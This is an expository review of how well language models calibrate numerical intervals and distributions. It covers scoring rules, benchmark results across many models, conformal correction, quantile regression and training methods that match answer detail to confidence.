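The miss is the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the value is inside. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of miss adds 20 points. If a model gives an interval of 2 to 4 and the true value is 6, the width is 2 and the miss is 2, so the score is 2 + 20 × 2 = 42. An interval of 0 to 8 contains the true value and scores 8. If the true value had been 3, the narrow interval would have scored 2 and the wide one would still have scored 8.

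Because of the factor 2/α, a model gets its best average score by reporting an interval that matches its own probabilities. Raising the upper end of a 90% interval by one unit always adds 1 point for width, but it reduces the penalty by 20 points if the true value is higher still. The change improves the average score as long as the chance of a higher value is more than 1 in 20, so the best upper end is the 95th percentile. By the same reasoning, the best lower end is the 5th percentile. The table shows the average scores for a quantity that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

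| 90% interval | Width | Coverage | Average Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the correct width | 16 | 59% | 63 |
| Correct width | 33 | 90% | 41 |
| Twice the correct width | 66 | 99.9% | 66 |

When true values range from single digits to billions, the largest ones would dominate the average score. Researchers can avoid this by taking logarithms of the true value and both ends of the interval before scoring. A miss by a factor of two then receives the same penalty whether the model is estimating the population of a village or a country.

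### Scoring a whole distribution

A model can also state a full predictive distribution, for example by naming a type of curve and its parameters. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades all of it at once:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here y is the true value, and F(x) is the probability that the model gives to values up to x. The term 1[x ≥ y] is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each x, the squared difference is the Brier score of a forecast that the quantity will be at most x. The integral adds up these scores over all x, and lower totals are again better.

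A point estimate counts as a distribution with all its probability on one number, and its CRPS is the size of its error. The next table gives the CRPS for several bell curves, first when the center is right and then when it is off by 20.

| Stated distribution | Center exactly right | Center off by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of 2 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Standard deviation of 10 | 2.3 | 14.5 |
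| Standard deviation of 20 | 4.7 | 12.0 |

A model that admits uncertainty loses a little when its estimate is right and gains more when it is far off.

### Ranges for rough estimates

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested the intervals that models state, using FermiEval, a set of questions from a school science competition. The questions ask for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and each answer is a power of ten. The researchers gave 500 questions to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model. The prompt allowed brief reasoning and asked for two whole numbers, L and U, so that the interval from 10ᴸ to 10ᵁ would contain the answer with a given probability.

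The models' 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. If the errors had followed a bell curve around the middle of each interval, the intervals would have needed to be almost three times as wide to contain it 99% of the time. Asking for more certainty also made little difference, for example with GPT-4o-mini.

| Requested probability | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage of intervals from token probabilities | Winkler score, stated | Winkler score, token probabilities |
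|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

(Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the penalty for a miss rises from 20 to 200.)

To build intervals from token probabilities, Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reply with only the exponent and looked at the 20 most likely tokens. They included exponents, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passed the requested level. For example, if 3 had a probability of 50%, 4 had 30% and 2 had 15%, the 90% interval would run from 10² to 10⁴.

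These intervals had much better coverage than the stated ones, but their Winkler score at 90% was worse. They must have been considerably wider, or further from the true value when they missed it. The two methods also used different prompts. Epstein and colleagues suggest that written reasoning inflates confidence, so part of the improvement may have come from skipping it rather than from using the token probabilities.

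Some of the reference answers are also unreliable. Pennsylvania covers about 119,000 square kilometers and a penny is 19 millimeters wide, so covering the state would take over 300 trillion pennies, which is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. The answer key says 10¹³, so a model that gave the correct range would have been marked wrong. Such errors lower the measured coverage, but they probably don't explain most of the shortfall, because the intervals from token probabilities contained up to 90% of the same reference answers.

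All three models were small and cheap, and by late 2026 they are old. Their results show that a model can be good at making rough estimates but bad at judging how accurate those estimates are. The results aren't a guide to the coverage of current models.

### Do models see only a slice?

To explain the flat coverage, Epstein and colleagues suppose that a model's information implies a full distribution, but that the model has access to only a slice of it in each conversation. The slice contains a fixed share β of the probability, and its position varies randomly between conversations. The model then reports the slice's percentiles as those of the whole distribution.

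A 90% interval from such a model contains 90% of the slice, and the slice contains a share β of the full distribution. If the full distribution is calibrated, the expected coverage is

β × (1 − α)

With β at 0.65, coverage would be about 59% for 90% intervals, 62% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. GPT-4o-mini's figures were 63%, 59% and 64%. With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the hypothesis fits reasonably well. But the figures would fit just as well if the requested probability had no effect on the model's intervals. Researchers need to test lower percentages to tell the two explanations apart, because the hypothesis implies coverage of only 39% for 60% intervals.

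Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) provide such a test with the same model in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*. They asked the model numerical questions from collections on finance, medicine and general academic knowledge, and had it give a lower and upper bound at five confidence levels from 60% to 95%. The last column of the table shows what the slice hypothesis implies for the medical questions if β is set to match the result at 95%.

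| Requested probability | Finance | General knowledge | Medicine | Medicine, slice hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 69% | 60% | 38% |
| 70% | 16% | 68% | 60% | 44% |
| 80% | 18% | 68% | 61% | 51% |
| 90% | 19% | 68% | 60% | 57% |
| 95% | 21% | 67% | 60% | 60% |

Coverage hardly changed with the requested probability, contrary to the hypothesis. In general knowledge, the 60% intervals contained the answer 69% of the time, whereas 60% intervals from a calibrated distribution would contain it 60% of the time. It seems more likely that GPT-4o-mini gave much the same interval whatever percentage the prompt named. Its medical intervals were almost perfectly calibrated when the prompt asked for 60% and far too narrow when it asked for 95%, although the two sets were probably about equally wide.

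Bahaj and colleagues also report that the length of the intervals had almost no correlation with the requested confidence, for either GPT-4o-mini or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is weaker evidence than the flat coverage, because the answers in the general collection went up to nearly 10 trillion, and a few enormous intervals could hide a consistent widening of all the others. On measures of relative length, the intervals did vary with the extent of the model's knowledge, but not with the requested confidence. The intervals thus seem to have reflected the models' uncertainty to some extent.

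The very low coverage in finance may arise because the questions refer to company reports that the prompt, as Bahaj and colleagues describe it, does not include. A sensible forecaster without the reports would give extremely wide intervals. In the other two collections, many answers are exact facts, such as the recommended number of vaccine doses, or results of calculations. Writing out the reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's average coverage from 68% to 80% in general knowledge and from 60% to 67% in medicine, probably because the model worked out more of the answers.

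Epstein and colleagues prove that if the slice hypothesis were right, a user could ask for a 90% interval many times and take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. The result would approach the interval that the full distribution implies. They didn't try this, and instead corrected the intervals using questions whose answers they knew. Bahaj and colleagues tried something similar when they merged three of GPT-4o-mini's intervals into one that spanned them all. Coverage rose from 60% to 71% in medicine and from 68% to 76% in general knowledge, so the intervals varied between calls. However, merging intervals can never reduce coverage, and the study didn't penalize width.

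### Forecasts of figures in the news

Newer models do better, but their intervals are still too narrow. Qin and Andriushchenko gave 11 models 1,000 questions about figures that appeared in the news between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search about 320,000 older articles before giving a median and a 90% interval. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, at 61.5%.

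With 1,000 questions, these percentages have a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain the shortfall from 90%. If the errors followed a bell curve and the intervals were well centered, Gemini's intervals would have needed to be about 30% wider to reach 90%, and DeepSeek's about 90% wider.

The prompt made the task easier by describing the model as a calibrated forecaster and telling it to use wide intervals if it found no relevant articles. Some questions also had answers that were already known. One asked how much rich countries had agreed to pay each year in climate finance by 2035, a figure they had settled in November 2024. Coverage may therefore have been lower on questions whose answers were still unknown.

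Models gave better intervals when the prompt named a percentage. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for an interval without one, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. The average log score also got much worse, going from 7.3 to 11.4 for GPT-5.4. If the range for Montreal was typical of ranges requested this way, it had roughly a two-thirds chance of containing the true population.

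In another test, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave wider intervals when the requested probability rose from 80% to 90% and 95%. They didn't widen them enough, so the intervals fell further short of the requested probability as it rose. Even so, these models clearly differed from GPT-4o-mini, which seemed to ignore the percentage it was given.

Qin and Andriushchenko also found that intervals were wider where estimates were less accurate, and took this as a sign that models adjust the width to the difficulty of the question. Their method would produce this pattern even in a model that made no adjustment, because they divided both the width and the error by the true value. Suppose a model always gives its estimate plus or minus 20%, and it estimates 100 for two questions. If the true value is 100 for the first, the relative width is 0.4 and the relative error is 0. If the true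 value is 10 for the second, the relative width is 4 and the relative error is 9. Both intervals run from 80 to 120, and the second looks wider only because the true value is smaller. Dividing the width by the model's own estimate would have avoided the problem.

Their finding that coverage falls for large quantities needs similar caution. Most models covered over 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Small quantities may be easier to cover because many are whole numbers, and an interval from 3 to 6 contains four of the ten possible values. The quantities are also grouped by their true value, which isn't available to the model in advance. Figures that turned out surprisingly high are more likely to be in the top group, and forecasters tend to miss those.

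### Distributions for population statistics

In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) calculated 178 averages and similar statistics from data on American health, job salaries and start-up funding, then asked models for a complete distribution for each. Most of the statistics described an unusual group, such as people who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have high cholesterol, so the models were unlikely to have seen the figure before. The models chose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and gave its parameters.

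The researchers compared the results with estimates from a few records drawn at random from the same group. The first three rows of the table show how often the estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than an estimate from the records. The last two rows give the models' average CRPS divided by the score for five records, so values above 1 are worse than the score for five records.

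| | Health | Salaries | Start-up funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini closer than 5 records | 74% | 37% | 51% |
| o4-mini closer than 10 records | 60% | 22% | 51% |
| o4-mini closer than 30 records | 38% | 9% | 51% |
| CRPS ratio, o4-mini | 1.17 | 2.42 | 1.01 |
| CRPS ratio, GPT-4o | 1.86 | 3.31 | 1.10 |

Renda and colleagues conclude that a model's distribution is worth about five data points on average, but the number varies widely by subject. In health, o4-mini's estimates were as good as those from a sample of 10 to 20 people, while for salaries they were worse than those from a sample of five. For start-up funding, the number of records made no difference, probably because a few companies raise so much money that even 30 records give an unreliable average.

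In health, o4-mini usually beat the five records but had a worse average CRPS. This can happen if a model is occasionally far off, or too sure of an estimate that is only moderately wrong. Combining o4-mini's distribution with five records was still more accurate than using the records alone about 70% of the time in all three areas.

The spread of the distributions was a poor guide to their accuracy. Models tended to be more accurate when they stated less uncertainty about health, but not reliably so for salaries or funding. They were overconfident about health and funding and underconfident about salaries. Changing the temperature, the amount of reasoning or the form of the request, such as asking for five percentiles instead of parameters, made no important difference.

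Some models may have confused their uncertainty about a group's average with the variation between its members. The prompt included a warning against this, but a model that still partly described individuals would give too wide a distribution. That might explain the underconfidence about salaries, although Renda and colleagues didn't test it.

### Fixed ranges, hard and easy

Researchers can also fix the width of the range and ask the model how likely the true value is to fall inside it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a test called LifeEval. The test gives the model a person's sex and current age, and asks it to guess the age at which they will die and to state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from American life tables, which give the chance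 of dying at each age. For a guess of 84 and a margin of one year, it is the chance of dying at 83, 84 or 85.

The life tables give the exact probability for every guess, so the researchers can check each stated probability individually, which they could not do by counting hits. They can also make the question harder or easier by changing the margin.

For the one-year margin, 11 models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the correct figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, but the correct figure was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

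This pattern appears whenever confidence changes less than it should. A model that always gave 60% confidence would be overconfident at one year and underconfident at 20. Michael and colleagues measure this with a slope that is close to 0 if confidence adjusts fully to difficulty and close to 1 if it doesn't adjust at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly depended on the question. The average slope was 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five models trained to reason at length. The reasoning models' average stated probability was 53.5%, close to the correct 54.2%.

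LifeEval also links calibration to rounding. The chat models gave multiples of five percentage points 91% of the time, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. But the link is weak for individual models. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded 99% of its probabilities and was better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rounded 49%. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a small independent test, similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct confidence values than Claude Sonnet 5 but was less well calibrated.

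The reasoning models' good results may not carry over to other quantities. Nearly all the uncertainty about an individual's lifespan is outcome variability, and life tables are public, so a model that can roughly reproduce them can work out the right probability. For the population of an obscure town, the model would have no such table to use and would have to estimate how far off its own guess might be.

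### How people do on such tasks

People are overprecise too. Psychologists have long asked people for ranges around their answers to factual questions, and Bahaj and colleagues describe overprecision as the form of overconfidence that such studies find most consistently. In a classic study by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, ranges that should have contained the truth 98% of the time missed it in roughly four cases out of ten, close to the 35% miss rate for the 99% intervals in FermiEval. The hard-easy effect was also first observed in people.

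The models and people were asked different questions, so these parallels don't show that models are about as overprecise as people. A fair comparison would give both the same questions, instructions and access to information. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) included one human tester, whose stated confidence was better calibrated than that of any of its 15 models, but one person is too few for a reliable baseline, and the test didn't ask for ranges.

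According to studies that Bahaj and colleagues cite, people give better ranges after seeing other people's answers. But when GPT-4o-mini saw several earlier intervals and proposed a new one, coverage fell from 60% to 51% in medicine and from 68% to 59% in general knowledge. However, the earlier intervals all came from GPT-4o-mini, so they contained no outside knowledge. Their agreement may also have led the model to narrow its range.

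### Models from the second half of 2026

The newest models still give intervals that are too narrow. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, GLM 5.3 and others on data analysis. Each task presents an invented situation and a table of data, and the model writes code to estimate a quantity, such as the effect of irrigation on soil erosion. Some tasks require 95% intervals, and these contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In 72% of the misses, the interval was reasonably well centered but too narrow.

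In tasks like these, a model can calculate much of the uncertainty from the data. But many of the tables replace important variables with several noisy measurements. The models may have treated these measurements as exact, which often makes an interval too narrow.

Models have nonetheless improved. Leban and colleagues give each model an error score that combines the errors in its numerical point estimates and intervals, so lower is better. GPT-5.5 scored 1.31 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.51. But models with greater general ability don't always give better numerical answers. Astra got 96% of the right-or-wrong tasks right, compared with 73% for GLM 5.3, yet GLM's numerical error score was 0.45, about the same as Astra's given how much the scores varied between runs.

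### Where the results disagree

These studies suggest very different degrees of overprecision. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), 11 models estimated statistics on health, personality and the labor market, and their 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. The best models in Renda and colleagues' study did much better on the comparable subjects of health and salaries. Over 80% of the true values were within two standard deviations of the model's estimate, a range that should contain about 95%.

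The wording of the prompts may explain part of this difference. In their main prompt, Renda and colleagues told the model to reason about the plausible range and gave typical values for the spread of a lognormal distribution, which may have discouraged very narrow answers. The models were also estimating different kinds of statistics. A national disease rate has a single published value, and a model that has partly memorized it may give a narrow interval around the wrong number. No such figure exists for the average weight of a randomly chosen group of patients, so the model has to work out an estimate.

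The studies also differ on whether more reasoning helps. Raising the effort setting from low to high increased Claude Opus 4.5's coverage of news figures from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1's stayed at 76% to 78%. Neither Hobor and colleagues nor Renda and colleagues found a consistent benefit. Reasoning made a clear difference for GPT-4o-mini on exam questions, and models trained to reason did far better on LifeEval. In both of those tests, a model could derive the answer or its probability from information it already had. More reasoning can't supply a missing fact, and it may even produce a convincing argument for the wrong number.

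Whether a user asks for a range or a probability could also matter, but no study here compares the two on the same questions. A researcher could ask a model for a 90% interval for each of 1,000 town populations, then ask in a new conversation how likely each population is to fall within its interval. Suppose the intervals contain 65% of the true values. If the model's probabilities average 65%, it is better at assessing ranges than producing them, and users would do better to propose their own ranges. If the probabilities average 90%, they are consistent with the intervals, and both are overconfident.

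## Correcting ranges and teaching models to match detail to knowledge

If a model's 90% intervals contain the truth only 65% of the time, users can correct them using only a record of how far the model has missed in the past, without knowing why it is overconfident. Developers can also train a model to give better ranges, or to leave out details it is unsure of.

### Widening intervals by past misses

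The usual correction is conformal prediction. A researcher first asks the model for intervals on a set of calibration questions with known answers. For an interval from L to U and a true value y, the score is

s = max(L − y, y − U)

If the true value lies outside the interval, s is its distance from the nearer end. If it lies inside, s is negative. The researcher sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks the one in position

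k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

where n is the number of calibration questions and 1 − α is the requested probability. Every new interval then grows by that score at both ends.

Suppose a model gives 80% intervals for the populations of ten towns, here in thousands.

| Town | Interval | Census figure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20–30 | 26 | −4 |
| B | 45–60 | 63 | 3 |
| C | 10–14 | 12 | −2 |
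| D | 70–90 | 61 | 9 |
| E | 30–38 | 37 | −1 |
| F | 15–22 | 27 | 5 |
| G | 50–64 | 57 | −7 |
| H | 25–35 | 32 | −3 |
| I | 80–100 | 114 | 14 |
| J | 12–18 | 19 | 1 |

Only five of the ten intervals contain the census figure. 0.8 × 11 is 8.8, which rounds up to k = 9, and the ninth-lowest score is 9. If the model gives an interval of 32,000 to 44,000 for another town, the correction moves each end out by 9,000, giving 23,000 to 53,000. If these had been 90% intervals, k would be 10 and the largest miss alone would determine the correction.

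The rule works because the new town's score is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking, so it has a 9/11 chance, or about 82%, of being no higher than the ninth-lowest of the ten old scores. By the same reasoning, 95% intervals require at least 19 calibration questions and 99% intervals at least 99. If a model's intervals are too wide, the chosen score is negative and the correction makes them narrower.

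The 82% is an average over all the sets of ten towns the researcher might have used. For four out of five of those sets, the corrected intervals' coverage would be between about 66% and 95%. With 500 calibration questions, the range would be about 78% to 82%.

### The gain in FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues applied this correction to the three models in FermiEval, whose 99% intervals had contained the answer only about 65% of the time. They report that after the correction, coverage was close to the requested level for all three. The Winkler scores, which penalize wide intervals and misses, also improved.

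| Requested probability | Average score of three models, before and after | Reduction | GPT-4o-mini, before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 → 21.9 | 25% | 27.9 → 20.8 | 26% |
| 95% | 59.5 → 43.0 | 28% | 55.6 → 42.7 | 23% |
| 99% | 292.7 → 118.8 | 59% | 237.6 → 109.0 | 54% |

The 54% reduction given in the paper's abstract matches GPT-4o-mini's result for 99% intervals. The average for the three models is 59% at that level and much lower at the other two. The gain is largest at 99% because each unit of miss adds 200 points to the score, so widening the intervals lowers the penalty for misses by more than it raises the penalty for width.

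For GPT-4o-mini, the corrected intervals also scored better than the intervals from token probabilities at every level (109 against 191 at 99%). But conformal correction, unlike using token probabilities, requires questions with known answers.

The intervals and answers in FermiEval are whole powers of ten, so the correction also comes in whole powers of ten. The smallest possible widening turns a range of 1,000 to 10,000 into one of 100 to 100,000. Some of that widening may also make up for mistakes in the answer key, such as the one about the pennies covering Pennsylvania, because the corrected intervals are calibrated to the key's answers, which are not always the true ones.

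### Limits of the guarantee

Conformal prediction works even if the model's own probabilities are badly wrong, but the new questions have to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that any new question could just as well have been one of them. For example, a correction based on well-known cities may be too small for obscure villages. Replacing the model can also invalidate the correction. *Range-GRPO* (2026) points out that further training can change a model's responses enough to break conformal prediction's guarantee, and gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones.

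The guarantee also applies only on average. Suppose a model's typical error is 2,000 people for well-known towns and 10,000 for obscure ones, but its intervals are equally wide for both. If there are equal numbers of each and the errors follow bell curves, correcting the intervals to 90% coverage makes each one extend about 12,800 either side of the estimate. The intervals then contain nearly all of the well-known towns' populations but only 80% of the obscure towns'. For the well-known towns, they are almost four times as wide as 90% coverage requires.

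Widening every interval by the same number of inhabitants can also produce negative populations. The correction of 9,000 from the ten towns would turn a village's interval of 2,000 to 3,000 into −7,000 to 12,000. Taking logarithms first, as FermiEval does, avoids this because the correction then divides the lower bound and multiplies the upper bound by the same factor. That factor is still the same for familiar and unfamiliar villages.

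*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes a correction that can vary with the case. The paper deals with reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, but the same approach could work for other numerical predictions. The reward model divides the possible values into slices of equal probability. For each calibration case, the researchers count how many neighboring slices are needed to include the true value, and they use the ranking rule to choose a number of slices for new cases. Slices are wider when the model's prediction is less certain, so the same number of slices covers a wider range. This makes intervals wider for harder questions only if the model's predictions tend to be less certain for those questions.

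Reliable coverage can require wide intervals. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) compared several conformal methods on ratings that language models gave to summaries and written reasoning. The methods that most consistently reached 90% coverage produced the widest intervals, while some methods with narrower intervals often fell below 85%.

### Combining repeated intervals

Epstein and colleagues' other correction combines many intervals for the same question and requires no known answers. The combined interval runs from the α/2 quantile of the lower ends to the 1 − α/2 quantile of the upper ends. This method relies on their hypothesis that a model has access to only a randomly placed slice of its full distribution in each conversation.

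To see why this would work, suppose the slice always contains a share β = 0.65 of the probability. The lower end of a 90% interval is the 5th percentile of the slice, so it lies between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of the full distribution, with every position equally likely. The 5th percentile of the lower ends is one-twentieth of the way along that range, at 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, which is the 5th percentile of the full distribution. The result is the same for any β. With 100 repeated intervals, the combined lower end would typically be between the 4th and 6th percentiles.

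However, the proof assumes that the model calculates the percentiles of its slice perfectly. GPT-4o-mini's intervals seemed to ignore the requested percentage, so it probably didn't. The full distribution also has to be calibrated. If a model has memorized a wrong population and gives nearly the same interval every time, combining the intervals will barely change them.

Epstein and colleagues also propose sampling many answers instead of asking for intervals, and choosing the temperature at which the spread of the answers gives the right coverage. This requires questions with known answers. They didn't test it because sampling so many answers was too expensive.

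### Training a model to predict percentiles

Developers can train a model to predict a percentile by penalizing misses unequally on each side. If q is the model's estimate of the percentile τ and y is the true value, the pinball loss is

τ × (y − q) if y is above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

For the 90th percentile, τ is 0.9. If the estimate is 110,000 and the town has 130,000 inhabitants, the loss is 0.9 × 20,000 = 18,000. If the town has 90,000, the loss is 0.1 × 20,000 = 2,000. The model therefore minimizes its average loss by setting the estimate so high that only one true value in ten exceeds it. Averaging the loss over all percentiles gives half the CRPS, so a model that learns many percentiles is learning the whole distribution.

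Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, trained Mistral-7B in this way to predict prices from product listings. They replaced the part of the model that produces the next token with one that produces 200 percentiles. Their model learned from actual prices, whereas Piskorz and colleagues used the same loss to train their probe on a model's own answers.

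The table compares it with three other methods. One is the same model trained to give a single price, and another is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with many example listings in the prompt. The third is a nearest-neighbor method, which takes its distribution from the prices of similar listings in the training data.

| | Amazon products | Used cars | Boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training listings | 500,000 | 350,000 | 8,000 |
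| Average error, median of the percentile model | 16.9% | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Average error, single-price model | 20.8% | 9.8% | 24.0% |
| Average error, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.5% | 275% | 30.0% |
| Calibration error, percentile model | 4.2 points | 5.4 points | 7.6 points |
| Calibration error, nearest neighbors | 1.0 points | 2.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Width of 95% intervals relative to the true price, percentile model | 0.92 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
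| Width of 95% intervals relative to the true price, nearest neighbors | 6.12 | 2.64 | 7.87 |

The calibration error is the average gap between each percentile and the share of prices that fell below it. The nearest-neighbor method was better calibrated than the language model on all three sets of listings, although Vedula and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned language models are inherently better at producing calibrated distributions. The language model's advantage was its much narrower intervals, and its calibration error was only slightly higher. Because the error is an average over 200 percentiles, it doesn't show how many prices fell inside the 95% intervals.

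The researchers had Claude remove listings with implausible prices, including from the test data. It removed about one in six Amazon listings. In a check, people agreed with more than 94% of its judgments, but a shop that used the model on unfiltered listings would still encounter more extreme prices than the test data contained.

This kind of training also requires a lot of data. The average error for Amazon products was 39.8% after training on 1,000 listings and 24.3% after 100,000. The trained model can no longer write text, so it can't explain its estimate or answer questions about anything but prices. Vedula and colleagues expect the method to work for other quantities but didn't test any.

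### Rewarding honest uncertainty

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's estimates of its own uncertainty without taking away its ability to write. The model writes several answers to each question, a formula gives each answer a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that if the reward depends only on correctness, the model has an incentive to guess when it is unsure.

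*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a penalty for misplaced confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence v between 0 and 1, and its reward is

c − (v − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. The average reward is −0.27 if the model states 90% confidence and 0.09 if it states 30%, which is the best it can do. In general, an honest model earns p² on average for an answer with a probability p of being right. It therefore can't gain by choosing an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence, because that earns nothing.

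According to the MIT EECS article *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, training a model to state how likely its answer is to be right reduced calibration error by up to 90% without making answers less accurate. But that probability is of limited use for a population estimate unless the question also specifies how close the estimate must be to count as right.

The negative Winkler score would be a natural reward for intervals because it already favors those that match the model's own probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) studies reinforcement learning for distributions over numerical answers. *Range-GRPO* and the paper on reward models also use intervals in reinforcement learning, but theirs describe the reward an answer should get, not the quantity a user asked about.

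Small changes to a reward can weaken the incentive to be honest. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses several scoring formulas to train models to forecast events, including the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. This score has no lower limit, so the researchers cut it off at about −6.9, the score for a probability of 0.1%. A model that gave 0.001% to an event that happened is then penalized no more than one that gave it 0.1%, so the reward does less to discourage extreme overconfidence.

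It is also unclear whether the model itself needs retraining. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing retraining with a separate calibrator given the same data and computing power. Without that comparison, researchers may credit retraining with fixing a distortion that a simpler program could have corrected.

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) built a calibrator of this kind from a small language model. It takes a question and another model's stated probability, and returns a distribution of possible probabilities. They report that its forecasts were generally more accurate and better calibrated than those of models fine-tuned for forecasting.

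However, Dai and colleagues couldn't teach the calibrator the width of that distribution from outcomes alone. Two distributions that both average 60% get the same penalty as each other whether or not the event happens, even if one has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points and the other 20. The researchers therefore also trained the calibrator on the spread of human forecasts. This problem is less serious for quantities, because the true value shows how far off an estimate was. Over many questions, a model can learn from those distances how wide its intervals should be.

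### Answering only as finely as the model knows

Another way to reduce overconfidence is to give a less detailed answer. If a model is sure that someone was born in 1879 but unsure of the exact date, it can say "1879". A reader who knows that the model answers this way can take the missing day and month as a sign of doubt.

DRAG, a method Yona, Aharoni and Geva introduced in 2024, produces such answers by repeated sampling. The model answers a question several times and is then given those answers, with instructions to replace them with the most specific answer consistent with all of them. If the sampled birthplaces are Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, the final answer is Germany. If the answers have nothing useful in common, the final answer is "I don't know".

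Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to match the level of detail in a single answer to their confidence. They asked about the births and deaths of 1,640 well-known people and sampled 20 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. For each question, they chose the most specific date or place on which at least 16 of the 20 answers agreed, whether or not it was correct. If at least 16 answers were usable but no date or place had that much agreement, they trained the model to say "I don't know". Most of the training answers were the model's own, rewritten to contain only the chosen level of detail.

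A small part of the training used questions on other subjects, such as who founded a company. For these questions, Ellinger and Groh supplied versions of the correct answer at several levels of detail and tested whether the model gave each version a higher probability than each of 20 false alternatives. The model then learned to give the most detailed version that passed this test, as long as all the less detailed ones also passed.

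### Scoring detail against error

A model could be right more often simply by giving vaguer answers, so Ellinger and Groh use a score that also rewards detail. A wrong answer scores −1, no answer scores 0, and a correct answer at level ℓ scores

G(ℓ) = log(Ω₀ / Ω(ℓ)) / log(Ω₀ / Ω*)

Ω₀ is the uncertainty before the answer, Ω(ℓ) is the uncertainty left after it, and Ω* is the uncertainty at the finest level. For dates, Ω₀ is 1,000 years and Ω* is one day. A correct year leaves one year of uncertainty, so it scores log(1,000) / log(365,000), or 0.54. For places, the researchers measure uncertainty by counting how many of the cities in their data remain possible.

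| Date | Score if correct | Place | Score if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.00 | City | 1.00 |
| Month | 0.73 | Region | 0.80 |
| Year | 0.54 | Country | 0.51 |
| Decade | 0.36 | Continent | 0.18 |
| Century | 0.18 | | |

If a model is certain of the year, adding the day and month improves its average score only if they are at least 77% likely to be right. Ellinger and Groh require 80% agreement, which is close to this threshold, so their rule suits the score well if agreement is a good guide to accuracy.

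### Gains and failures

The next table gives the average scores for four models. The fixed limit, included as a simple comparison, cuts every answer to the same level of detail, such as the year. Ellinger and Groh chose the best limit for each model after seeing the test results, which gives the fixed limit an advantage.

| | Original | DRAG | Best fixed limit | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | | | | |
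| LFM2.5-1.2B | −0.74 | −0.36 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | −0.33 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| **Places** | | | | |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −0.34 | −0.35 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.12 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.19 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Training improved all four models on dates and the three smaller ones on places. The trained models scored clearly higher than the fixed limit for Ministral on dates and for LFM and Qwen on places, but their other advantages over it could be due to chance. For Gemma, always stopping at the year worked better than training. Gemma's best result on places (0.33) came without training, from prompting it to give a broader answer when details were uncertain.

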